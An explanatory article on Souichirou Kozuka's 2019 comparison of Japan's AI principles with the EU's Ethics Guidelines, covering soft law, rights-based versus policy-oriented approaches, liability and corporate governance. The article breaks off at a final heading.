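# Souichirou Kozuka's Comparison of Japanese and European AI Governance

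## The article and the documents it compares

Souichirou Kozuka is a professor of law at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. In 2019 he published "A Governance Framework for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Uniform Law Review* (volume 24, pages 315–329). By then governments had started to write principles for artificial intelligence (AI) but had passed few laws about it. Kozuka compared the principles expert groups had written for the Japanese government with those another expert group had written for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). He found that the two sides have similar ideals, but that Japan starts from the society its government wants to bring about, while Europe starts from the rights of individuals.

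The *Uniform Law Review* is the journal of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts treaties and model rules to make different countries' private law the same or compatible, for example on contracts and leasing. Principles for AI are somewhat removed from that main work, but an AI system that runs over a network crosses borders easily, and a developer who offers it in many countries may face different rules in each. Kozuka had already argued in *Japan’s Response to New Technologies* (2018) that a governance framework would be useless without international coordination, because the internet does not stop at borders. He has also written on Japanese liability rules for space launches and nuclear damage, and on how Japan and other Asian countries approach legal harmonisation.

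Kozuka took part in some of the work he describes. The earliest of the documents came from the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body run by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He was not yet a member when that document came out in July 2017, and his name is not in the ministry's membership list for the Conference and its two subcommittees at that time, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*. He joined later, probably in 2018, and appears in the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, a list attached to the Conference's draft report for 2019. He remained a member until at least March 2025, according to the ministry's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025).

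A separate council under the Cabinet Office wrote the second Japanese document. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) does not list Kozuka among the council's members in April 2023, but it does not establish who served in 2018 and 2019. He did not help draft the first document, but by 2019 he was a colleague of many people who had. This may affect how he describes the Japanese side, although his 2018 article freely criticises the ministry's text, for instance for leaving out enforcement.

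According to the abstract of his 2019 article, Kozuka first asks what new challenges AI poses for governance. He then reviews responses by private bodies, individual countries and international organisations, and chooses the Japanese and European initiatives for comparison because they are relatively advanced. Next he examines how each of them meets these challenges and whether the world needs to harmonise such efforts. He ends by briefly discussing what lawyers can do at the global level.

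### Soft law and hard law

Much of the comparison depends on the legal distinction between soft law and hard law. Soft law consists of rules or principles that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. Hard law is legally binding, and courts or regulators can enforce it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, is hard law, and a company that breaches it can face a fine. The Japanese ministry's 2017 guidelines are soft law, and their drafters described them that way. Kozuka makes the same distinction in a later blog post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI*, which contrasts the voluntary commitments of soft law with the binding AI regulation that the EU was by then preparing.

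The article compares Japanese and European principles as they stood in 2019, when both were non-binding soft law. It predates the better-known contrast between Europe, which regulates AI by statute, and Japan, which prefers not to.

### How the documents came about

Japan's communications ministry convened its first study group in 2015, three years before the EU adopted an AI strategy. The table follows Kozuka for most of the Japanese events and mainly Larsson (2020) for the European ones. Larsson, a scholar of law and technology at Lund University, cites Kozuka's comparison in that article, *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*.

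| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2015 | The ministry's first study group meets: twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, with no lawyers. It reports in June. |
| February–June 2016 | A successor with 47 members, a few of them lawyers, meets and reports. |
| April 2016 | Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposes an international debate on AI principles to the G7 group of large advanced economies. |
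| October 2016–May 2017 | The Conference toward AI Network Society, with 34 members and four advisors, works on principles for developers. |
| 28 July 2017 | The Conference publishes the AI R&D Guidelines. |
| October 2017 | The ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hold a symposium on AI policy, where two Conference members present the guidelines. |
| April 2018 | Japan's Cabinet Office sets up its own group on principles for AI. The EU adopts its AI strategy, which leads to the High-Level Expert Group. |
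| December 2018 | The High-Level Expert Group issues a draft of its Ethics Guidelines. |
| 29 March 2019 | The Japanese government adopts the Social Principles. |
| April 2019 | The High-Level Expert Group publishes the final Ethics Guidelines. |
| May 2019 | The OECD adopts its own AI Principles. |

Takaichi took an early version to the G7. The handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, had eight principles. The following year, the Conference published nine in its "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, explained that the Conference had prepared the draft guidelines for discussion in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD.

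### The AI R&D Guidelines

The guidelines of July 2017 are addressed only to people who research and develop AI systems. They have four parts: basic philosophies, definitions, principles, and comments on the principles. Kozuka warns that the principles, which attract attention because they look like rules, make sense only together with the other parts. The guidelines as a whole are based on a vision of a future "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with networks of AI systems and link data, information and knowledge freely and safely.

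The five basic philosophies are:

1. to achieve a human-centred society, in which everyone enjoys the benefits of AI networks while human dignity and individual autonomy are respected;
2. to share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law, together with best practices;
3. to balance the benefits of AI networks against their risks, by promoting open research and fair competition and by reducing the danger to people's rights, with full respect for democratic values such as academic freedom and freedom of expression;
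4. to stay neutral between technologies and avoid placing an excessive burden on developers;
5. to review and revise the guidelines as the technology develops.

Kozuka sorts these into two pillars. The first is a commitment to human society and the basic values of civil society. The second is that the instrument should be non-binding, technologically neutral, internationally shared and open to revision.

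Kozuka groups the nine principles by purpose, as the guidelines do. One principle, collaboration, is meant to promote the benefits of AI. It holds that developers should make sure their systems can connect and work with other systems. The comments mention common data formats, open interfaces and fair licensing of patents, including patents essential to a technical standard.

Six principles address risk:

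- *Transparency*: developers should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. Kozuka expects this to be hardest for systems that keep learning after the developer has finished the initial code. On his reading the developer still has to make it possible to check afterwards how such a system learned and came to cause harm.
- *Controllability*: developers should test a system before anyone uses it. The comments add human supervision and the option of shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.
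- *Safety*: a system should not harm life, body or property through its actuators, the parts with which a machine acts on the physical world.
- *Security*: besides keeping information confidential, intact and available, a system should run as intended, free of steering by outsiders, and withstand physical attacks and accidents.
- *Privacy*: this covers the peace of personal life, personal data and the secrecy of communications. Developers should assess the effects on privacy in advance.
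- *Ethics*: developers should respect human dignity and autonomy, and take measures against unfair discrimination that results from prejudice in the data a system learns from.

The remaining two principles are meant to make AI acceptable to its users. User assistance means providing interfaces that are easy to use and offer timely choices, and taking socially vulnerable users into account. Accountability means giving users and other stakeholders information about the system's technical characteristics and involving them through dialogue.

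Translation complicates any comparison of such lists. Kozuka finds the English word "explainability" strange, and notes that the Japanese term he pairs with it, *setsumei sekinin*, usually means "accountability". Japanese and European headings with the same name may therefore refer to different ideas.

### The Social Principles

The second Japanese document, the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, came from higher up in the government. The government's council for promoting its integrated innovation strategy adopted it on 29 March 2019, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *報告書２０１９概要* (2019), a summary of the Conference's report for that year. The document serves "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society that uses AI, robotics and connected sensors to pursue economic growth and solve social problems at the same time.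 Its basic philosophy consists of three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It also describes an "AI-Ready Society", one that has changed its schools, companies, public services and institutions enough to use AI well.

Seven principles follow:

1. human-centric AI;
2. education and literacy;
3. privacy protection;
4. security;
5. fair competition;
6. fairness, accountability and transparency;
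7. innovation.

The first principle rules out any use of AI that infringes the fundamental human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and leaves people to decide how they use AI. The second calls for teaching AI literacy from early childhood and for retraining working adults and the elderly. The privacy principle gives more protection to more sensitive data, so medical history or a criminal record needs more care than semi-public facts about a person's social life. Under the security principle, society should weigh the benefits of automation against new dangers, since AI cannot always handle rare events or deliberate attacks.

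Unlike the ministry's guidelines, these principles are addressed to society at large, and above all to legislators and government agencies. They cover matters that a software developer could not deliver, such as school curricula and competition policy. Developers and businesses were to have a separate set, "R&D and Utilization Principles", which the Social Principles provide for but do not set out.

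The Cabinet Office group could draw on the earlier guidelines, and Kozuka predicted in 2018 that it would produce more or less similar rules. He was partly right. Dignity, privacy, security, transparency and accountability all reappear, and fair competition and innovation had already appeared in the third of the ministry's philosophies. Education was new as a separate principle, and Society 5.0 replaced the Wisdom Network Society as the guiding vision.

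### The Ethics Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members from universities, industry and civil society, including representatives of Google, Bosch and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Google also had a seat on the Japanese ministry's Conference. According to Larsson, the Expert Group based its guidelines on the idea of trustworthy AI, which should be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Robustness is both technical and social, and it is required because a system can do harm despite good intentions.

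The guidelines cover the second and third components and leave the first to existing law, which in Europe already included the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the GDPR, and directives on product liability and discrimination. The line between ethics and law is still blurred, because the ethical requirements include privacy and non-discrimination, which European law already protects.

The text then moves from the general to the practical. At the foundation are four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand and check what a system does. To put them into practice, the group listed seven requirements:

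1. human agency and oversight;
2. technical robustness and safety;
3. privacy and data governance;
4. transparency;
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
6. societal and environmental wellbeing;
7. accountability.

The last part is an assessment list that companies can use to examine their own systems. More than 350 organisations tried it in the second half of 2019, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020.

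The two sides also define AI differently. Alongside its guidelines, the European group published a definition of AI systems as human-designed systems that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment through data, interpret that data and decide on the best action. The Government of Japan considered an earlier European definition, found the idea of intelligent operation too vague, and chose to treat AI as "highly complex information systems in general".

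It drew that definition from the European group's work of December 2018, including the draft Ethics Guidelines, so the Japanese drafters had read the European draft before they finished their own text. Some of the agreement between the two documents may therefore come from borrowing rather than from two societies reaching the same view independently.

Kozuka probably worked from the final Ethics Guidelines, not the December draft. Larsson, who cites his article by page, describes it as a comparison of the Social Principles with the "Ethics Guidelines", his name for the April 2019 text. The final European text also came out less than two weeks after the Social Principles, so an author with the finished Japanese document would soon have had the finished European one too. This evidence is indirect, since Larsson does not discuss which version Kozuka used. The version could matter for the comparison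 because the European text changed before publication. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, complained that industry representatives and their allies had softened draft wording on prohibited uses of AI such as autonomous weapons.

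## Policy goals in Japan, individual rights in Europe

In his central comparison (p. 322), Kozuka found, according to Larsson, that the Japanese and European ideas of AI governance have two elements in common. Both hold that AI should be human-centric, and both are committed to democracy and the fundamental rights of individuals. But he found that Japan's Social Principles are more "policy-oriented", while the European Ethics Guidelines take a "rights-based" approach.

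### What the two sides share

"Human-centric" is a loose term. Kozuka made it more specific in a later blog post for the ECGI, where he explained that the use of AI should not lead to a dystopia in which AI controls people through algorithms. The Japanese council had the same worry, and in its statement on dignity it rejected a society in which people depend too heavily on AI, or in which the pursuit of efficiency leads to AI being used to control their behaviour. The European group has a corresponding principle of respect for human autonomy and a requirement of human agency and oversight.

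Japan and Europe agree on rights. The Government of Japan put constitutional rights into its first principle, and the European group relied on the EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law.

The English text of Japan's Social Principles never uses the word "democracy", though it recommends listening to people who have difficulty making themselves heard. Japan's AI R&D Guidelines of 2017 refer to democratic values, so Kozuka may have had that earlier document in mind as well. The European group named democracy and the rule of law among its foundations. Both bodies invited public comments before they finished, and the European draft drew more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

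Agreement on general principles was common at the time. Larsson cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who identified 84 documents with ethical principles for AI and found broad agreement on five: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found that the documents differed widely in their interpretations of these principles, their reasons for considering them important and their proposals for carrying them out. Almost any two documents of the period would have shared most of the headings that Japan and Europe share, so the reasons behind the headings, which Kozuka's distinction concerns, are more informative.

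### Two starting points

Larsson reports Kozuka's two terms without defining them, but the documents suggest what they mean. Principles are policy-oriented if they start from the society a government wants to bring about and work out what people should do with AI to get there. They are rights-based if they start from the rights individuals already hold and work out what developers and users of AI owe them. Kozuka is not among the 25 council members listed in the Social Principles, so "policy-oriented" is his reading of the document rather than a drafter's account of its purpose.

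The wording of the Social Principles fits his description well. Their introduction starts with Japan's low birth rate, ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation, and presents AI as a key technology for dealing with such problems. The document expresses each of its three basic values as a kind of society. Dignity, for example, is a feature of the society Japan should build, whereas European law treats it as belonging to each person. Under the principle on innovation, the government should even reform regulations that impede it.

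The European group, by contrast, began with existing rights, such as dignity, individual freedom and equality. It derived four ethical principles from these rights, and seven requirements from the principles.

Both documents combine policy goals with individual rights. The Japanese clause on constitutional rights is a flat prohibition, with no exception for uses of AI that would benefit society. The European requirement of societal and environmental wellbeing covers more than an individual could claim as a right. The documents differ little in content on the matters they both cover, such as privacy and discrimination.

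The Japanese and European principles differ more clearly in emphasis. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Social Principles protect people through privacy and security but also guide the active use of AI through education, fair competition and innovation. None of the seven European requirements is about any of these last three. Ichikawa (2025) compared Japan's 2022 AI strategy with those other countries announced between 2020 and 2022, and found that Japan's referred to governance far less often. This supports Kozuka only indirectly, because a national strategy is mainly a plan for promoting AI.

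Some of this difference comes from the choice of documents. The High-Level Expert Group put its ethics in the Ethics Guidelines and much of its policy advice in a later set of policy and investment recommendations. The Japanese council combined ethics and policy in one document and left the detailed principles for developers and businesses to others. The communications ministry's Conference published separate AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. If the Social Principles were compared with both European documents, Europe would look more policy-oriented than it does in Kozuka's comparison.

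The order of reasoning still differs, however, and a side-by-side list does not show this. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a table that checks nine AI guidelines, including these two, against a list of values. Such a table can show that both documents include privacy, but not whether they include it because individuals have a right to it or because a society that uses AI well needs it.

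The starting point could matter when a right conflicts with a social benefit. Under the Social Principles, the balance between using and protecting personal data depends on "the cultural background and common understanding of society". A person's privacy would then depend partly on what other people accept. The European group also allows trade-offs, but it holds that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. The Japanese ban on infringing constitutional rights limits this contrast. Kozuka's finding is therefore best described as a difference in starting point, with some difference in emphasis and little in content.

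### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications. The system learned from the company's past hiring decisions, which mostly favoured men, and gives lower scores to applications with features more common among women, such as a career break. A well-qualified woman applies and the company rejects her. Neither she nor the recruiter knows why the system gave her a low score.

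Shortly before the Social Principles came out, S&T Office Tokyo's news item *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions* mentioned fears of this kind of case, in which AI could take gender into account in hiring without even the employer knowing. The Social Principles distinguish three sources of bias in data: statistics, social conditions and malicious intent. The applicant's problem comes mainly from social conditions, since the system learned from a workplace that preferred men.

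The sixth Japanese principle, on fairness, accountability and transparency, fits the applicant's case best. It calls for AI that treats people without unjustified discrimination on grounds such as gender. It also calls for appropriate explanations of when AI is in use, how its operators obtained and used the data, and what they did to ensure appropriate results. But the council wrote these principles mainly for the state, and expected businesses to adopt and follow their own. The applicant could cite this principle and ask the company for an explanation, but if it refused, the Social Principles would give her nowhere to complain. She might do better to take her case to a member of parliament as evidence that the country needs a new rule.

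In Europe she would rely on the fifth requirement, on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, together with those on transparency and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group addressed these requirements to organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, so they apply to the company. The company could have worked through the group's assessment list before using the system. Under the guidelines, decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect, and those people should have an accessible way to obtain redress if AI harms them unjustly. This gives her a better argument against the company than the Japanese text does, but the guidelines are voluntary, so the company can still ignore her.

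So neither document gives her anything she could enforce. The laws already in force in 2019 gave her more, and they differed considerably between Japan and Europe.

| Area of law in 2019 | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sex discrimination | A 2006 directive bans direct and indirect discrimination in recruitment. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. | The Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires equal opportunity in recruitment. It covers indirect discrimination only for a short list of criteria, such as height or willingness to relocate. |
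| Personal data | The GDPR lets her obtain her data. It also restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and in most such cases lets her demand human review. | The Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets her request the data that the company holds about her. It has no general rule on automated decisions. |
| Where she can turn | A court, or a national data protection authority that can fine the company. | A labour bureau that can advise the company and make recommendations to it, or a court if she seeks damages. |

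Both routes have gaps. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Meister* case that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions helps the applicant less if a recruiter seriously considers each application and treats the score as one factor. Larsson notes that the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI acknowledged that a lack of transparency makes breaches of the law hard to identify and prove.

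Japan's list of criteria for indirect discrimination does not include career breaks, so a woman who has taken one would have to show that the company treated her worse because of her sex. That is difficult if the system never had information about her sex. The Social Principles' clause on constitutional rights would not help her much in court either, because Japan's Supreme Court held in *Mitsubishi Jushi*, a 1973 case about hiring, that constitutional rights do not apply directly between private parties. The clause itself has no such limit, so as a statement of ethics it may go further than the constitution does as law.

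AI laws have since added to the difference. The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and attaches binding duties to it. Japan's AI Promotion Act creates no enforceable rights or duties, according to the International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI*. The current guidelines from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications leave businesses to take precautions voluntarily. NBR, an American research institute, warns in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that people sometimes mistake this for a hands-off approach. It isn't hands-off for the applicant, because the older employment and data protection laws still apply.

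### Does Europe protect rights or manage risk?

The legal scholars Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the European half of Kozuka's distinction. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, they argue that the EU's AI rules use the language of rights mainly as cover for managing risks to the system as a whole. They are responding to what they describe as an academic consensus, whose leading statement, in their view, is Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), which presents European technology law as human-centric and driven by rights.

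Mei and Sag start from the view that laws are practical responses to historical circumstances. They write that European states have tried since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to stop any one of them from dominating the others, and that the EU continues this effort through rules that limit risk and keep its members in balance. AI could upset that balance if one state gained control of it. In their account, rights are regulatory tools that help hold a divided continent together. They then compare European and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation.

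Two documents related to the Ethics Guidelines give their view some support. The High-Level Expert Group that wrote the Guidelines later recommended a risk-based approach to regulation, and the Commission's White Paper proposed separating high-risk uses of AI from all others.

But the objection applies only partly to Kozuka's claim. Mei and Sag direct it at binding laws, chiefly the GDPR and the AI Act, and their argument is largely about why the EU regulates. Kozuka's term describes how a group of experts developed a set of ethical principles. The group could start from individual rights even if the Commission that appointed it cared mostly about stability. The historical argument also does little to distinguish rights-based documents from others, because a wish for balance between states could explain almost any European rule.

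Managing risk can also be a way of protecting rights. A regulator may class recruitment software as high-risk because the software threatens applicants' right to equal treatment. Mei and Sag themselves describe how the GDPR lets people see, correct and erase their data, and how the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million. A rejected applicant can use such rights whatever the EU's motives for granting them.

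The objection is more useful as a warning about the label "rights-based", which Mei and Sag say makes other jurisdictions look as if they care less about rights. Readers of Kozuka's comparison could easily draw that conclusion about Japan, but the clause on constitutional rights shows that it would be too simple.

In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, James Wright (2023) studied official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three experts who had served on the committees that wrote the principles. He argues that Japanese AI ethics complements the government's utopian visions of a technological future and conceals a deeply conservative approach that reproduces inequality and discrimination. Like Kozuka, he sees the principles as starting from a desired society, but he is much more sceptical that the government will bring it about. Someone in the applicant's position has reason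 to share his doubt, because a promise of an inclusive society does not change how a company hires now.

### How other scholars have used the article

The article has received little discussion. The fullest is Larsson's, which is one paragraph in a short section on China and Japan. He reports the similarities Kozuka finds between the Japanese and European approaches, and the contrast between Japan's focus on policy goals and Europe's on individual rights. He also quotes Kozuka's prediction that code will take over part of the law's role. He does not check the contrast against the wording of the documents or mention Kozuka in his conclusions. His summary is good evidence of what Kozuka wrote, but it does not independently confirm that Kozuka was right.

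Larsson argues that AI governance has to move "from principles to process". He observes that ethics guidelines share a core of values but contain few procedures for putting them into practice, and he expects legislation, methods of assessment and technical standards to supply more. Kozuka's finding of common ground helps his argument by showing that the shared core extends to Japan. Larsson leaves open how easily the move to procedures will happen. They should follow if guidelines came first simply because the technology developed so fast, but industry will resist them if it favoured guidelines for their lack of force.

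The difference between policy and rights affects which procedures each side needs, but Larsson does not use it here. Principles that start from individual rights need ways for people to obtain an explanation, complain and get redress, while those that start from a desired society need ways to check whether the government is making progress towards it.

Few other traces of the article have been found. Wright lists it in his references, but his abstract, which describes a study of policy documents and interviews, does not mention Kozuka's distinction. No sustained discussion of the article in Japanese has been found. Mei and Sag name Bradford, Paul Schwartz, Daniel Solove, Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards as scholars who see European technology policy as rights-based, but they do not name Kozuka. That view was already familiar in privacy law. In 2014, Schwartz and Solove described privacy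 as a fundamental right in the EU, in contrast to American law. Kozuka's account of Japan was less familiar. Bradford's book, the best-known work on the subject, compares the EU with the United States and China, which leaves room for Kozuka's comparison with Japan.

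## Why Japan chose soft law, and what could make it work

The EU followed its voluntary guidelines with a binding AI law, while Japan continued to rely mainly on soft law. Kozuka explained Japan's preference in his 2018 paper on the AI R&D Guidelines, before he compared Japan with Europe. In 2020 and 2021, he turned to how to make such principles effective. James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* cites Kozuka's 2019 article for the idea of "state-induced self-regulation" and for the point that Japan governs other areas of science and technology the same way.

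### Self-regulation at the government's prompting

State-induced self-regulation means rules that an industry applies to itself at the government's prompting. In his 2018 paper, Kozuka describes three situations in which Japan uses it. In the first, a statute gives an industry the power to work out detailed rules. In the second, a statute already contains the rule, and companies use self-regulation to commit themselves to one interpretation of it. In the third, no statute exists yet, so there is only self-regulation. AI was in the third situation in 2018.

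The government's role distinguishes the Japanese guidelines from the well-known, non-binding Asilomar Principles of 2017, which academics and industry leaders drew up privately.

The drafters gave no explicit reason for avoiding binding law. Kozuka infers from their remarks on how fast AI was developing that they thought an early statute might stifle a young technology. Doing nothing was also risky, because people may reject a technology they do not trust. Officially backed self-regulation was supposed to win that trust without fixing the rules too soon.

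Some European countries have also reassured the public through strict liability, which makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, even without fault. For example, a person whose house subsides because of a mine does not have to show that the operator was careless. Japan has such rules for mining and nuclear damage, but Kozuka calls them rare exceptions, even though German law influenced much of Japanese private law. Japan extended strict liability in the 1970s only after pollution had done widespread damage, and its 2016 space law was aimed more at helping launch companies compete abroad. This history explains why nobody proposed strict liability for AI, but not why Japan avoided milder binding rules, such as a duty to test a system before selling it.

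The choice of soft law also affected which body discussed AI and which topics it could cover. A proposal to change the law would have gone to a formal council, or at least to an official study group. The Conference toward AI Network Society was a looser body under the ministry's policy research institute, and it could discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which other ministries oversee. Kozuka thinks this freedom made the guidelines more idealistic than a bargain between interested parties would have been.

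One of the drafters Wright interviewed recalled that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said that humans must control it. The drafters settled on abstract, non-binding wording that both sides could accept. If this recollection is accurate, the experts chose soft law partly because it allowed them to agree.

### Liability and the "safe harbour"

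Kozuka finds that the drafters of the 2017 guidelines carefully avoided the subject of liability. They wrote of "risks" without making clear whether these included the risk of being sued. They asked developers to test systems in advance, but didn't say whether a developer who skipped the tests would be liable for an accident. Kozuka believes they did not want to influence how courts would decide this. The guidelines also say developers should build safety, security and privacy into the design of a system, but they don't mention enforcement or provide any consequence for failing to do so.

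Kozuka also objects to the emphasis on explanation, arguing that to be accountable is to be answerable for results, and that a provider may have to take responsibility whether or not it explained the system. In Japanese it is tempting to read accountability as only a duty to explain, because the term for it, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means "responsibility to explain". Suppose a company sells a diagnostic system to a clinic and accurately explains how it works and how often it makes mistakes. If the system then misses a tumour, the company has done its part under this narrower reading, and the clinic or the patient bears the loss.

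If the guidelines settle so little about responsibility, it is unclear why the government did not leave them to industry. Kozuka tentatively suggests that, since the principles all address developers, their purpose is to offer a "safe harbour", a set of steps that protects those who take them. He doubts that compliance would free a developer from liability altogether. It might show only that the developer had no bad motive.

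That would be weak protection, because liability in Japan normally depends on negligence, and a developer with good intentions can still be negligent. A court could give the guidelines more weight by treating them as evidence of the care a competent developer takes, but they would then also count against developers who ignored them. Developers would also need to know what following the guidelines involves. It is hard to prove that someone did or did not "pay attention to" whether a system is verifiable.

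Other ministries were already dealing with liability in their own fields. In March 2018 a study group at the transport ministry concluded that the existing scheme for compensating accident victims needed some changes for self-driving cars, but no radical restructuring. Liability for AI in general remained an open question. In *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) repeated a warning that victims may receive nothing if it is unclear whose negligence caused the harm, that the Product Liability Act has a limited scope, and that a provider may lack the money to pay.

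### A matter for the board

By 2020 many governments had AI principles, and the problem was getting companies to act on them. In *Implementation of AI principles by commercial entities*, Kozuka (2020) argued that a company should treat the principles as a matter of corporate governance, the system by which directors run and supervise a company, and that copying them and publishing them as its own policy is not enough. The paper appeared in Japanese in a journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The issue is dated 2020, but Kozuka cites a January 2021 report, so he must have finished the paper after that.

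Companies are more likely to put AI principles under corporate social responsibility, which in Japan often means good works that a business does when it has money to spare. Kozuka prefers to compare them with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity also costs money without directly earning any, but under official Japanese guidelines it is an investment and a duty of management. Of the three large companies he describes, Sony apparently gave the work on AI principles to its social responsibility department, and NEC to a company-wide division. Fujitsu put it under a committee chaired by its president, which made top management directly responsible.

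Directors might object that they have to serve the shareholders and that following AI principles costs money. Kozuka's first reply is that people will not accept AI they distrust, so responsible development is in the shareholders' long-term interest. But in March 2021 slides published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he pointed out that if people trust AI in general rather than particular companies, a careless company can profit from the trust that careful ones have earned.

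Kozuka's other reply is that directors should limit the social harm of AI, as they should limit damage to the environment, even when doing so is not profitable. A company may profit from a cheap system with poor privacy protection because its customers cannot see the defect, while other people suffer the harm. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and pollution is the standard example.

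This is a better reason to want companies to behave well than to expect them to. Pollution is also the standard example of why regulation is needed, because companies seldom pay for harm to others unless someone makes them. Kozuka's own models include hard law. A British act of 2015 requires companies to report what they do to keep slavery out of their supply chains. A French law of 2017 requires large companies to plan how to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they may have to pay damages if they fail to.

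AI products also have supply chains, in which one company may write the algorithm for another and pay a third to prepare the training data. Kozuka therefore wants companies to pass the principles on by contract. A company that orders an AI system would require the developer to follow them, and reserve the right to inspect its work and to end the contract if it found a breach. The developer would then be contractually bound by principles that are not legally binding on their own. The employer that rejected the job applicant, for instance, could have required its software supplier to check the training data for bias. The applicant would benefit only indirectly, since she is not a party to the contract and normally could not enforce it.

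Kozuka notes that Japanese rules that protect subcontractors and control standard terms might make some of these clauses invalid, and that a foreign supplier may have to obey different rules at home. He also considers whether insurers could cover AI risks only for companies that apply the principles, much as a fire insurer can insist on fire alarms. But after an accident the insurer would have to find out what every supplier had done, and suppliers that are not its customers might refuse to help.

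### The singer revived by AI

Kozuka illustrates bad governance with the case of Misora Hibari, one of Japan's most popular singers after the Second World War, who died in 1989. In 2019 the public broadcaster NHK showed a programme about a project to recreate her voice with AI and have it sing a new song. The artificial Hibari then appeared in NHK's New Year's Eve music show, and a well-known artist called the performance blasphemy.

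The project team had consulted the singer's son, members of her fan club and the new song's lyricist, who listened to successive versions. NHK stressed that they had all approved the result. Kozuka, discussing the case in a talk in January 2021, argued that "if everyone decides together, then no one really took responsibility". Steffek and Sumida (2025) published an English transcript of the talk in *Corporate Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

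Kozuka does not take sides on whether the performance was acceptable. He also does not think NHK should have asked more people, since any choice of whom to ask would have been arbitrary. In the Japanese paper, published in the journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he explains that if one party had clearly made the decisions, the performance would have been that party's interpretation of Misora Hibari, like an actor's portrayal of a historical figure. Critics would have known whom to criticise, and others could have offered a different interpretation. Because no one was responsible, people could take the AI version for the singer herself.

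The case shows why a list of principles is not enough. NHK could claim that it had consulted people and respected the dead, which would satisfy many people's idea of ethical AI. But it had no person or body that had to defend the decision.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Kozuka borrows a theory from the economist Albert Hirschman to explain how society can influence the AI that companies make. In Hirschman's theory, members of a group or customers of a firm can leave (exit), complain (voice) or stay and go along with it (loyalty). In Kozuka's version, exit means consumers stop buying AI products they distrust, voice means people tell companies what they object to and companies respond, and loyalty means the state makes a law and everyone obeys it.

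The English transcript is unclear about whether the Japanese principles rely on exit, voice or loyalty. According to Steffek and Sumida, Kozuka described loyalty as obedience to law and said that Japan's principles "rely on this approach". But he then added that the principles as a whole are not based on law, and said he hoped customers would pay slightly more for products that respect them, which sounds like exit. In the written paper, both the Japanese text and Kozuka's English abstract clearly identify AI governance by companies with voice, and present exit and loyalty as the alternatives. The remark about relying on loyalty is therefore probably a slip in speech or translation.

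Kozuka bases his case for voice on the weaknesses of exit and law. Consumers cannot easily judge an AI product, so they do not know when to leave. A label for trustworthy AI might help, but many responses were critical when the European Commission proposed one in 2020. Law has difficulty with cases that are legal but troubling. For example, a health app may give medically sound advice to a user who wants to be thinner than doctors recommend, and the user may conclude that someone has rigged it. The legal limits on AI versions of dead singers are also unclear.

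Kozuka argues that AI principles are non-binding because law cannot properly describe some of the norms that AI needs. Law assumes that people own and control things, but it is often unclear who owns data. He doubts, for example, that a court could hold a developer liable for training AI on biased data the way it holds a manufacturer liable for an unsafe product. In a departure from his 2018 explanation, he denies that the principles are non-binding because soft norms are desirable, and he warns that such norms may change nothing in practice.

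Kozuka probably overstates the difficulty of putting the norm into words. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, so legislators have managed to write down at least part of it. But developers owe that duty to regulators, and the question of compensation, Kozuka's example, is harder.

Voice also has a weakness, which is that the company decides how to respond. Wright describes an early case from 2014, when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence faced public anger over a journal cover that showed a female robot as a maid with a broom. The society set up an ethics committee, some of whose members later advised the communications ministry. The protest led to guidelines in 2017, but they did not mention sexism, and the society told its members that it had no pressing plan to check research against them.

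### A law to make companies keep their promises

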